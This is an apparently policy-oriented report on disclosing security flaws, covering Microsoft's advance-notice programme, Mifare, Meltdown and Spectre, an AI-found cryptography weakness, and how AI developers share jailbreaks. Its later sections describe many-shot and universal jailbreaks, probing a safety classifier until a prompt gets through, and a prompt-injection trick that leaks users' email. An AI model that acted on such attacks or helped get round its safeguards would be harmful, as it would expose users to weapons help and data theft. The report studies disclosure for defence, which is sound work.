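An expelled member loses early information and a membership it can advertise. The threat of that loss may deter carelessness or a quick sale, but it is less likely to deter a government that has placed someone inside the company. Besides DPTech, Microsoft dropped the Russian company Positive Technologies in 2021, after the United States imposed sanctions on it for helping Russian intelligence with hacking. The reason was the company's other work, and nobody had announced a leak. The suspicions over Exchange and SharePoint arose after DPTech's removal, but neither leak has been confirmed, so they don't prove that expulsion failed.

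Tiers can keep the most sensitive details among fewer companies, but Microsoft used them mainly to give trusted members more notice, which left the information at risk for longer. After the Exchange attacks, Naraine called for Microsoft to close the top two tiers. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, suggested a return to 24 hours' notice for every member. Ben Hawkes of Google Project Zero believed the programme helped attackers more than defenders. Microsoft kept the longer notice for members without a reporting duty.

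The argument for longer notice is that members need time to write a protection and check that it won't block legitimate activity. Six hours may be too short for that but long enough for an attacker to write an exploit. Microsoft's *Vulnerability shielding*, a November 2026 announcement of a new security product, warns that attackers can now turn a vulnerability into a working exploit within hours. But it reports that 38% of critical exposures from the monthly patches stay unpatched for more than five days. If so, a leak six hours early would usually add little to the time attackers already have.

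Microsoft could also mark each member's copy, for example by changing the names in its test code. If an unaltered copy became public, the mark would identify the member that had received it. The label in the 2012 code was a similar clue, but it pointed only to Microsoft. Microsoft hasn't said whether it marks copies today. Two members could find the marks by comparing their copies, and an intruder who stole a marked copy would cast suspicion on an innocent member. Marks would be even easier to remove from a jailbreak or a malicious email, because an attacker could reword the text.

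Sending a detection rule without an explanation would reveal less than sending test code. Microsoft withholds test code from the restricted members, but it still gives the others technical details and occasionally test code, and it requires all members to write their own protections. A finished rule can also help attackers, as the filter rule that Amazon published for React2Shell reportedly gave exploit writers a clue. A model developer could send security companies a trained classifier without the prompts it was built to catch. The companies could then block many attacks without reading an example, but anyone who obtained the classifier could test prompts against it until one got through.

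There is little evidence on whether the 2025 limits have worked. In Slashdot's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts China's Early Access to Bug Disclosures, PoC Exploit Code* (2025), Childs welcomed them as "a positive change, if a bit late", reasoning that earlier leaks had involved Chinese companies. That reasoning rests on one confirmed breach and several suspicions. Fewer attacks in the days before a patch would be a better sign, but the number of attacks also depends on how many flaws attackers find on their own. The reports that members send Microsoft after 30 days could help measure the programme's benefit by showing how many attacks their early protections stopped, but Microsoft doesn't include those figures in its public description of the programme.

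## Flaws that could not be fixed quickly in Mifare, Spectre and cryptography

Nearly all the flaws in the Linux, Xen, React and Microsoft cases had a patch by publication day or soon afterwards, so an early warning gave its recipients time to test or install a fix. The purpose of a warning is less obvious when nobody can replace the faulty part quickly. Some people argue that publishing such a flaw is pointless because only attackers can use the news. Three cases test that claim: a chip in travel cards and office passes, the processors in most computers, and the mathematics that protects internet traffic.

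### The Mifare Classic card

Mifare Classic is a contactless chip from the Dutch company NXP. By 2008 it was in London's Oyster card, the new Dutch travel card (the OV-chipkaart) and the passes for many offices, including Dutch ministries. The card and the reader each prove that they know a secret key, using a cipher that NXP had never published. The cipher is built into the chip's circuitry, so nobody could update the cards already in use.

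In December 2007, the researchers Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz told a hacker conference in Berlin that they had worked out much of the cipher by photographing layers of the chip through a microscope. A team at Radboud University in Nijmegen studied the messages between cards and readers instead, and by early March 2008 it could clone an access pass.

The team warned the Dutch government first, because the government's own buildings depended on the card. Within days the university also told NXP and Trans Link Systems, the company behind the OV-chipkaart. On 12 March, about a week after the first warning, the university announced the weakness publicly, and the interior minister, Guusje ter Horst, informed parliament. The researchers withheld the method for almost seven more months, until a conference in October.

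Building owners and transport operators could respond without a new chip. The Dutch government tightened checks at its buildings, adding guards at some, and began replacing civil servants' passes. A guard who compares faces with photographs can stop someone carrying a cloned card. Transport for London relied on its central computers, which it expected to detect a cloned Oyster card and block it within a day. It moved new cards to a stronger chip around the end of 2009. NXP announced a successor, Mifare Plus, in March 2008. The new chip could work like the old one until an operator had upgraded its readers, then switch to a well-tested cipher.

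Trans Link Systems used the time less well. Specialists from Royal Holloway, University of London, reviewed the Dutch card that spring and recommended planning for a new chip, but the company kept issuing cards with the old one. Early in 2011 the journalist Brenno de Winter showed that anyone with a cheap reader and some downloaded software could add credit to a card. Cards with a different chip arrived that autumn, more than three years after the warning. The company maintained that fraud was limited, which may explain why it didn't change the chip sooner.

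### The Dutch court's decision

NXP asked a court in Arnhem to block publication of the October paper. It claimed copyright in the cipher and argued that the paper would help criminals before owners could replace the affected systems. The court refused on 18 July 2008.

The judge started from freedom of expression, which the European Convention on Human Rights allows a court to restrict only when necessary. The public had an interest in learning about serious faults in a chip it used every day, and the university had given warning several months before publication. The judge also reasoned that any damage to NXP would come from its having made and sold a deficient chip, not from the researchers' article.

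That last argument is right about who is to blame, but a published method could still help people clone cards. NXP's case for secrecy was weak because other people already had much of the information. Nicolas Courtois, Nohl and Sean O'Neil had published an attack on the cipher in April, and Nohl's group was about to publish its work on the chip. An injunction against Radboud would have delayed only one of several descriptions of the flaw.

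The October paper, *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* by Flavio Garcia and colleagues, described how to recover a secret key from one or two login attempts with a genuine reader, in less than a second on an ordinary computer. This helped attackers, but it also corrected the advice owners had been getting. TNO, a Dutch research institute, had concluded in February that attacking the travel card would require expensive equipment and that the risk was limited for the time being. Owners could see from the paper that changing the keys more often would achieve little, since an attacker could recover the new ones just as fast.

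### Meltdown and Spectre

Processors save time by predicting what a program will do next and starting on it early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces of the data can remain in its cache, a small, fast memory. Another program can work out that data by timing how long memory takes to respond. Meltdown and Spectre, two groups of attacks that exploit this, affected most of the processors in use, and removing the cause entirely would have required new chips.

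Jann Horn of Google Project Zero reported Spectre to the chip designers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, and Meltdown soon afterwards. Project Zero's usual 90-day disclosure deadline would have expired at the end of August. AMD later told Congress that Google had extended the deadline twice, finally to 9 January 2018. The flaws became public on 3 January, 216 days after Horn's first report.

The embargo included Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Google's own cloud business. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Intel had also told some of its Chinese customers, including Lenovo and Alibaba. Several Linux companies knew too. But Greg Kroah-Hartman, the kernel maintainer, complained that Intel had stopped them from working together for much of the time, and that Debian had to catch up after publication.

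Outsiders worked out the secret flaw largely from the repairs. In late 2017 the Linux developers were rushing in a large change that separated the kernel's memory from that of ordinary programs. The change would slow computers down, and the public explanation didn't seem to justify the rush. On 26 December an AMD engineer explained on a public mailing list why AMD's chips didn't need it, and mentioned speculative memory access. That note is the closest thing to a leak in the known record. *The Register* reported on 2 January that Intel processors had a serious design flaw, and by the next day an outside researcher had shown a working attack. Google and the other discoverers then published their findings six days earlier than planned.

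Independent rediscovery was a greater risk for Meltdown and Spectre than for a typical flaw. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that would put the chance of rediscovery over seven months at a little over 3%. Three teams independently found Meltdown and two found Spectre, and all of them reported their findings. They were following the same public research, including a July 2017 blog post by Anders Fogh, who had tried to read kernel memory this way and failed. An attacker could have read the post too, though Intel told Congress that it knew of no attacks.

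### What the chip mitigations protected and cost

No single update dealt with everything. The original disclosure covered three variants, each with its own mitigation.

| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Mitigation | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown | Read the operating system's memory from an ordinary program, mainly on Intel chips | Hide most of that memory while ordinary programs run | Slight for most home use, larger for databases and storage |
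| Spectre, variant 1 | Trick a program into reading past a limit in its own memory | Find and change vulnerable code, and give web pages less precise clocks | Usually small, but developers could not be sure of finding every vulnerable place |
| Spectre, variant 2 | Steer the processor's guess about where a program will jump next | Update the processor's built-in code, or compile programs with a Google technique called retpoline | Small with retpoline in Google's experience, larger with some processor updates |

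In tests in January 2018, Intel measured performance losses of up to 2% on ordinary data centre calculations and up to 25% on one demanding storage test. Red Hat measured losses of about 1% to 20%. The loss therefore depended on what a company used its computers for, and a customer could find out how large it was only by measuring it.

Early warning gave the large cloud providers a clear advantage. Google had protected its cloud against all three variants by December and said it had received no complaints about speed. On publication day, Amazon announced that only a small single-digit percentage of its rented machines still needed protection. Microsoft had scheduled restarts for the following week and had to bring them forward.

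Smaller competitors began work on Spectre the day it became public. DigitalOcean told its customers that Intel's strict embargo had limited its ability to understand the possible impact. Bryan Cantrill, the chief technology officer of Joyent, complained that others had had "a six-month head start". Several excluded hosts, including Scaleway and Packet, set up a shared chat channel to share what they learned. Even the Xen project had no patches ready when it published its advisory, so hosts that used Xen couldn't depend on its advance-notice list this time.

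The US government's cyber emergency team, US-CERT, learned of the flaws from the public reports. Intel told a congressional committee that it hadn't informed officials beforehand because it had seen no sign of exploitation. Google had left the decision about telling officials to the chip makers. At a Senate hearing in July 2018, Senator Maggie Hassan objected that the companies had known for months about a weakness in the government's computers. Senator Bill Nelson thought it very likely that the Chinese government had known before the American one, because Intel had warned Chinese companies. Alibaba, one of those companies, denied passing anything on, and no public evidence contradicts it.

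Leaving CERT/CC, which usually advises the public on such flaws, out of the early warning also led to impractical advice. CERT/CC first told people to replace their processors, since nothing else would remove the flaw completely, but nobody could buy an unaffected replacement. It soon changed the advice to installing updates.

The long embargo did not produce reliable mitigations either. On 22 January 2018 Intel asked everyone to stop installing its update for Spectre's second variant, because it made some computers restart unexpectedly. A Microsoft update had already left some older AMD machines unable to start. Early publication shortened the companies' testing by six days, which is little compared with the seven months of the embargo. The faults seem more likely to have been missed because too few people, with too few kinds of computer, could test the updates in secret.

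A design change took longer still. In March 2018 Intel announced that processors due later that year would have built-in protection against Meltdown and Spectre's second variant, but software would still have to handle Spectre's first variant. The published papers led researchers to related flaws, such as Foreshadow in August, and gave Intel a better idea of what its next designs had to withstand.

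### The cryptography notice of December 2026

In 2026, AI models found weaknesses in cryptography that much of the internet relies on. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, not in AI models. The AI developers Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models.

A browser and a website use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key over an open connection and to check that the site is genuine. Its security depends on certain mathematical problems being impractical to solve. A powerful quantum computer could break the two most common methods, RSA and elliptic curves, so NIST, the US standards agency, had already approved replacements based on other problems, known as post-quantum cryptography. Better methods exist, as a better option did for travel cards, but a great many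 servers, browsers and devices have to adopt them.

The companies told the US government first, the opposite of what Intel did in 2017. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that talks began in the summer and stayed secret for months. By that account, the developers had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive networks and breaks other countries' codes, was among the first to know.

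| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| From summer | The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, hear from the developers. |
| By 2 December | Several large technology companies receive private briefings. |
| 2 December | The NSA announces that AI companies have found weaknesses and urges a faster switch. |
| 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirms the discovery. |
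| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that their models found the weaknesses. |

Eight companies endorsed the government's advice on the day it appeared. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Political Wire's *Eight Tech Giants Make Urgent AI Encryption Warning* (2026) quotes an Axios report that the endorsement followed private briefings. Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026) reports that Britain's cyber agency heard from its American partner through classified channels. The British agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid, and expected that criminals would remain unable to use it.

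Neither the government nor the companies have named the affected algorithms. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI also declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards so that their models don't help people develop similar attacks.

### The official advice

The NSA told the operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement with CISA and the White House cyber office, it added that the discoveries did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". NIST (2026) advised organisations in general to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, starting with high-risk and critical systems. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. The NCSC kept its deadline of the end of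 2030 for the highest-priority systems, though Whitehouse stressed that this was not optional.

Ordinary users have less to do. Jacob Hoffman-Andrews and Erica Portnoy of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, advise them to keep their software up to date (*What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*, 2026). Users' apps and browsers will then switch to post-quantum encryption when the makers adopt it. Whitehouse estimated that this encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic.

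The NSA's advice also gave outsiders clues to the secret. It asked operators to list the algorithms they use and to look particularly for certain kinds, including all elliptic curves except two of the larger ones. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that the popular 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had believed. The NSA still accepted RSA and a larger curve as a stopgap. But Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, points out that earlier NSA guidance had already specified those two choices, so they might have been in the advice even without a new attack. Hurst also argues that people don't need to settle the question to know what to do.

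That is true for an organisation that can switch at once. One that needs a year must choose a stopgap, and to choose well it needs to know which methods are affected. People guessed when this information was not public, and some guesses were stronger than the official advice. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, telling people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Prince explained that Cloudflare had been briefed but could not share all the details. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, notes that he later retreated to recommending the NSA's guidelines.

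Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, objects that the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy, so everyone else has to rely on rumours. Soghoian expects the resulting panic to cause a rushed migration that costs more than a planned one and disrupts important systems. The NSA is also an awkward choice to tell first, because a code-breaking agency may want to use a weakness before others fix it. Soghoian suggests that the NSA may already have known about these weaknesses, but there is no public evidence either way.

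Anthropic had handled other cryptographic results more openly that year. In July it described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of the AES cipher, neither of which affected a system in use (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). In November it privately showed several cryptographers a theoretical attack related to the post-quantum standards. It published the work on 30 November, with an expert panel's finding that the attack did not threaten those standards in practice. Knodel praises the panel but notes that rumours spread before publication, partly because the panel had announced itself and promised a statement (*How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, 2026). Other experts could check the panel's judgement once the paper was out, but they cannot yet check the December weaknesses unless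 they have been given the undisclosed details.

### Whether publication is pointless without a fix

Defenders, not only attackers, can gain from publication, because they can protect themselves before they can remove the flaw. Dutch ministries could post guards, and cloud companies could hide the kernel's memory. An organisation worried about its encryption can switch its most sensitive connections first.

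People also keep buying the faulty part while a flaw is secret. Suppose a city issues 20,000 travel cards a month and each card lasts five years. If the chip's maker keeps a flaw secret for seven months, the city issues another 140,000 faulty cards, some of which will still be in use almost five years after the announcement. A buyer who knows about the flaw can choose another chip or sign a shorter contract, even if nobody can repair the cards already in circulation. Radboud's announcement in March 2008 warned buyers about the flaw without explaining how to exploit it.

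With encryption, some of the harm from delay is permanent. The NSA warns that adversaries already record encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later. Switching to a stronger method can't protect messages that have already been recorded, so each month between the first private reports and the December notice left more messages open to later decryption. An earlier notice might not have protected many of them, since officials had been recommending the switch for years and many organisations had put it off. But a confirmed discovery is a stronger reason to hurry than the prospect of a future quantum computer. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the two companies brought their own plans forward.

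The case for secrecy is stronger when only the method is withheld. A bank can start replacing elliptic curves without knowing the details of an attack on them. Cryptographers need those details to check how serious the attack is, but a trusted group could do much of that in private, as the panel did in November. Radboud's paper shows that publishing a method can help owners too, by revealing which stopgaps are useless.

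Publication most harms people who can't afford to respond. A small landlord with Mifare locks in 2008 might have had no money for guards or new readers, and the October paper made those locks easier to open. Many such systems stayed in use for a long time. In 2024, when Philippe Teuwen of the security company Quarkslab described a hidden backdoor in one brand of compatible card, hotels in several countries were still using such cards.

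## Sharing jailbreaks among AI developers

A jailbreak that gets past one model's safeguards often works on a rival's, because developers train their models by similar methods and on much of the same text. A weakness in a common encryption method similarly affects every product that relies on it. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several models has to decide how many developers to warn, and a developer that learns of one has to decide whether to warn its competitors.

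### Informal notices in 2023 and 2024

At first, people who found jailbreaks made their own arrangements for telling developers. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, designed jailbreaks on open models and found them easy to adapt to commercial ones. They shared their methods with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to DailyAI's *New study reveals how easy it is to ‘jailbreak’ public AI models*. A Google spokesperson replied that the problem affected language models in general.

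In April 2024, Anthropic published a jailbreak that used very long prompts and worked on its own models and other companies'. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) explains that the company had already briefed other developers and shared the details in confidence with researchers at universities and competing firms. Nobody had a complete fix. Further training of the model only made the attack take more work. Checking and altering prompts before they reached the model worked better, and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

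Anthropic published anyway because it wanted more researchers to work on mitigations and expected others to find such a simple method soon. It also judged that the models of the time couldn't yet cause catastrophic harm. That judgement supported publication in 2024 but would be harder to defend now. By June 2026, AI agents could find unknown software vulnerabilities unaided, according to *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026).

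These notices depended on the finder's goodwill and contacts, as Vercel's early warnings about React2Shell did. Anthropic didn't name the companies it had briefed or say how long they had to prepare.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. At first, the Forum helped members notify each other's researchers about work they were publishing, including several of Anthropic's jailbreaks. On 28 March 2025 it replaced these occasional briefings with a standing agreement, which all six companies have signed.

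The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out what members may share:

- exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
- threats, such as a group that is trying to manipulate a model or gain access to it
- model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks

The agreement covers serious risks to national security and public safety, so it presumably excludes a jailbreak that only makes a model insult people. The agreement is also voluntary, and nothing the Forum has published suggests that members must report what they find.

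Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for safety and security. The Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses. For example, a company can test its own systems with a jailbreak that a rival has shared, or create training data to fix the vulnerability. The Forum designed its legal arrangements partly to comply with competition law, which limits what rivals may tell each other. The law was evidently still a difficulty in June 2026, when Meserole, the Forum's director, asked Congress for clear guidance on which security information companies may share.

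The Frontier Model Forum has published little about how the agreement works in practice. Its February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had shared "security vulnerabilities and jailbreak repositories" and improved safety procedures. They had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. The May brief added that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but neither document describes any of these improvements. The Forum hasn't disclosed how many jailbreaks members have shared, which companies supplied them, how soon after discovery other members learned of them, or how many models were safer as a result.

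The Forum could publish the number of jailbreaks shared each quarter and the median time recipients took to test their own models against them. Like Openwall's embargo records, these figures could be public without helping an attacker. Meserole argues that such channels should favour useful information over volume, so a low count wouldn't necessarily mean the exchange was failing. A median delay of several months would be harder to justify.

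The Forum's public documents mention neither an end date for secrecy nor a later advisory, so a jailbreak that one member shares with the other five could stay private indefinitely. By contrast, a flaw reported to the linux-distros mailing list must become public within 14 days, and Anthropic followed its confidential briefings in 2024 with a public paper. Secrecy is defensible while a jailbreak still works on some models, but customers may never learn that it worked.

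Members have stronger reasons to share some kinds of information than others. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company announced that they would use the Forum to exchange information about Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). Copying takes business from each of them, so each gains directly from cooperating. But a company that warns a rival about a jailbreak improves the rival's product and may reveal a weakness in its own. Longpre and colleagues suspect that such competition keeps some developers from passing on reports.

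### Deployers outside the Forum

Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all members of the Forum, develop their own models and are also large deployers, renting out other companies' models through their clouds. They are in the same position as the three cloud companies in the email example, and the permitted uses would apparently let them use what they learn to improve a safety classifier. Their customers could then benefit without hearing about the jailbreak.

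There is no public evidence that any deployer outside the membership receives warnings through the agreement. The 2025 announcement restricted sharing to member firms. The February 2026 update described a planned trial with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies", and the May brief mentioned government partners and wider distribution of safety tools. None of these plans includes early warnings for the banks, hospitals or software firms that build on the models. As of September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed no further update on the exchange. A member can presumably still warn its own customers about flaws it finds in its own models.

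This exclusion harms deployers less when the flaw is a jailbreak than when it is a prompt injection such as the email trick, which all 5,000 firms could do something about. The trick might not be serious enough for the agreement to cover, but if it were, six of the world's largest technology companies could learn of it while the firms whose customers were losing their mail did not.

In August 2026, another group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, proposed a channel that would include deployers. It had more than 120 members, among them Visa, BlackRock and Capital One. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that members would confidentially report security incidents, misbehaving agents and near misses, and the alliance would notify the affected parties. The proposal was a draft for public comment, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had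 not joined the alliance. Amazon and Microsoft take part in both groups, but the Forum's limits on use would probably stop them from passing a rival's jailbreak to the alliance.

Outside tests show that the Forum's agreement has not made its members' safeguards equally strong. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 could each be jailbroken for under $300. SpaceXAI is not a Forum member, but Google had been party to the agreement for 16 months. In reports dated 17 and 18 November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attempt would defeat the chemical weapons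 safeguards at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

These results are only indirect evidence about sharing. Google may have received the relevant jailbreaks and decided that a stricter classifier would block too many legitimate chemistry questions. Google might also have done worse without the agreement. The Forum could help settle this by publishing its own figures.

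### CERT/CC's note on two jailbreaks

Someone who finds a jailbreak can report it to CERT/CC, which warns the developers privately and then tells the public. In January 2025, CERT/CC published a note by Cullen about a jailbreak of ChatGPT. CERT/CC had notified OpenAI on 16 December, and OpenAI had replied and mitigated the flaw. In this case, with a single developer that responded, the process worked much as it does for ordinary software.

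The CERT Coordination Center's note *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, published on 25 April 2025, describes two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' services with almost identical wording. One affected eight services and the other affected seven of the same eight. The table shows what the note records about each company.

| Company | Notified | Days before publication | Statement in the note |
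|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | An ordinary jailbreak, with a promise to improve protection |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X, for Grok | 8 April | 17 | None |
| Microsoft, for Copilot | No entry | Unknown | None |

DeepSeek argued that the jailbreak had exposed no real internal data, because the model had invented the supposed secrets. It therefore called the problem a conventional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's design. CERT/CC recorded the company as "not affected" by that jailbreak, even though its own note lists DeepSeek among the affected services. A reader who saw only the status could easily conclude that DeepSeek's model had resisted the attack.

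The advice on solutions was just as hard to use. CERT/CC wrote that various companies had provided statements and changed their services, but it published only DeepSeek's statement and didn't identify the companies that had made changes. Some companies may have answered in private.

The note listed which services were affected and what an attacker might ask them to produce, such as malware or phishing emails. It also included CERT/CC's view that the jailbreaks were of low severity on their own. But it gave deployers no model versions, no repair dates, no mitigation they could install, and no way to test whether their own products were still exposed. It also didn't cover copies of the models that Meta, Mistral AI and DeepSeek offered for download.

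The note outlined the idea behind each jailbreak, so some attackers may have gained more from it than deployers did. It would have served deployers better if it had left out those outlines and included the missing versions and dates. Still, anyone choosing a model could learn from the note that the same weakness affected most of the market, which the Forum's exchange doesn't show.

### Confidentiality agreements in bounty programmes

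Developers also receive jailbreaks through bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. To report those that concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a researcher has to apply, be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without its consent. OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover all prompts, model answers, findings and communications.

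Some secrecy is justified because a working jailbreak is dangerous until the developer can block it, and an answer that explains how to make a weapon remains dangerous afterwards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that agreements should keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential. They object to keeping everything else secret permanently, because this hides from the public how often safeguards fail and how quickly developers respond.

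The agreements can also keep information from people who need it to defend their own models. A researcher who finds a jailbreak through OpenAI's programme may suspect that it also works on Grok. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether the researcher may warn SpaceXAI. OpenAI could share the jailbreak through the Forum, but SpaceXAI isn't a member. The bounty programme's terms could therefore keep the researcher silent for years while other companies' models remain vulnerable.

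Some researchers refuse to sign confidentiality agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote critical comments on Hacker News, an online forum, about OpenAI's programme for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, including one from a person who was interested in the subject but thought a confidentiality agreement was a lot to ask. A few comments are weak evidence of a general boycott, but people who don't join have few places to report a jailbreak other than social media, where attackers can read it as soon as the developer does.

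Reporting without a bounty programme can be fruitless. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including partly blacked-out instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from acknowledging such reports, because a written record could help someone prove negligence. They don't show that this explains the lack of a further reply from SpaceXAI, and an understaffed inbox could also explain it.

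Anthropic has since opened a less restrictive channel for reporting jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks, after the US government intervened over the model. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The channel doesn't pay for reports and covers only one model and one kind of harm, but it shows that a developer can ask researchers to delay publication without barring it permanently.

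### Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks

Google launched a bounty programme for its AI products in October 2025 but excluded jailbreaks. In SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the company says it doesn't consider a reward programme "the right format for addressing content-related issues". The rewards are meant for reports of security flaws and abuse that Google can judge and pay for promptly. The programme would probably still accept something like the email trick, because it covers attacks that send out a victim's sensitive information without approval. Whether an attack qualifies therefore depends largely on what it does to other users.

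Google wants people to report harmful answers through the feedback buttons in its products. *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) gives two reasons. The buttons record the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety staff need to diagnose the problem. Fixing the problem also requires long-term training of the whole model, which doesn't fit a process built around individual bugs.

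The point about training is somewhat persuasive. FAR.AI found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Paying for each one could be expensive and might do little to fix the underlying weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can act faster than Google suggests, because some methods let them block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Their reply is convincing for models that Google hosts, where it can update a classifier centrally, but it doesn't help with downloaded copies.

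The point about technical details is weaker, since a reporting form can ask for the model version and how the person accessed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried the feedback buttons, which let them complain about a single answer but not describe a method. They received no acknowledgement. So while Anthropic can send Google a detailed jailbreak through the Forum, an unaffiliated researcher has no comparable way to do so.

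### FLARE-AI and the reporting systems it connects

In June 2026, Longpre and colleagues proposed FLARE-AI, a shared reporting system meant to save researchers from approaching each company separately. They first compared 12 existing systems run by developers, government agencies, security coordinators and public databases of AI incidents. Only three let people report anonymously, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. One of OpenAI's forms had 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, had 53.

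A researcher whose jailbreak worked on five companies' models might have to fill out five such forms. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers passed reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Their evidence comes from public policies and interviews with 49 experts in 2025, so it would leave out much of what Forum members exchange in private.

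FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. It refers people who have such material to the proper authorities, because even holding the evidence can be illegal. Everyone else fills in at least six fields. The system turns the answers into a standard file that other organisations' software can read and suggests recipients based on the models named. The reporter chooses among them, or downloads the file and sends it independently. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy by default, so a break-in would reveal less than the one on the old vendor-sec server did.

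One possible recipient is VINCE, the platform that CERT/CC uses to coordinate responses to software flaws. CERT/CC staff would review the report and, if they thought it necessary, arrange disclosure with affected developers and with companies that build on their models. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project, says CERT/CC could also issue CVE numbers and public notes so that users know about the flaw. Unlike the Forum's agreement, this route is intended to reach deployers. The 2025 note suggests that CERT/CC would need much more detail from developers to make such warnings useful.

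FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it opened to the public on 1 July 2026. According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to take them. For other organisations, it produced a list of suitable recipients and a file for the user to send them. This may still save time, since Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could otherwise take a day or more. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster mitigations.

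The proposal by Longpre and colleagues has two limits that matter particularly for deployers. It leaves to later work the flaws that spread when someone adapts a model or builds a product on it, which is how the email trick would reach most of the 5,000 firms. Sending one report to many recipients also increases the risk of early publication, because some of the suggested recipients are incident databases that publish what they receive. A careless choice of recipients could make a working jailbreak public before any developer had blocked it.

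### A clearing house with a limited embargo

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to manage the whole process. It would check who was submitting a jailbreak and grade the report on a common scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Forum proposed one such scale in November 2026. The clearing house would then tell every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable repair. It could also host shared examples for training safety classifiers. When the embargo ended, it would help the researcher publish, pay them a reward from a fund the developers supplied, and publish how long each model took to fix.

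X heard about the two jailbreaks in CERT/CC's note 33 days after OpenAI did. Under the proposal, both would have heard on the same day, and customers could have compared the companies' repair times.

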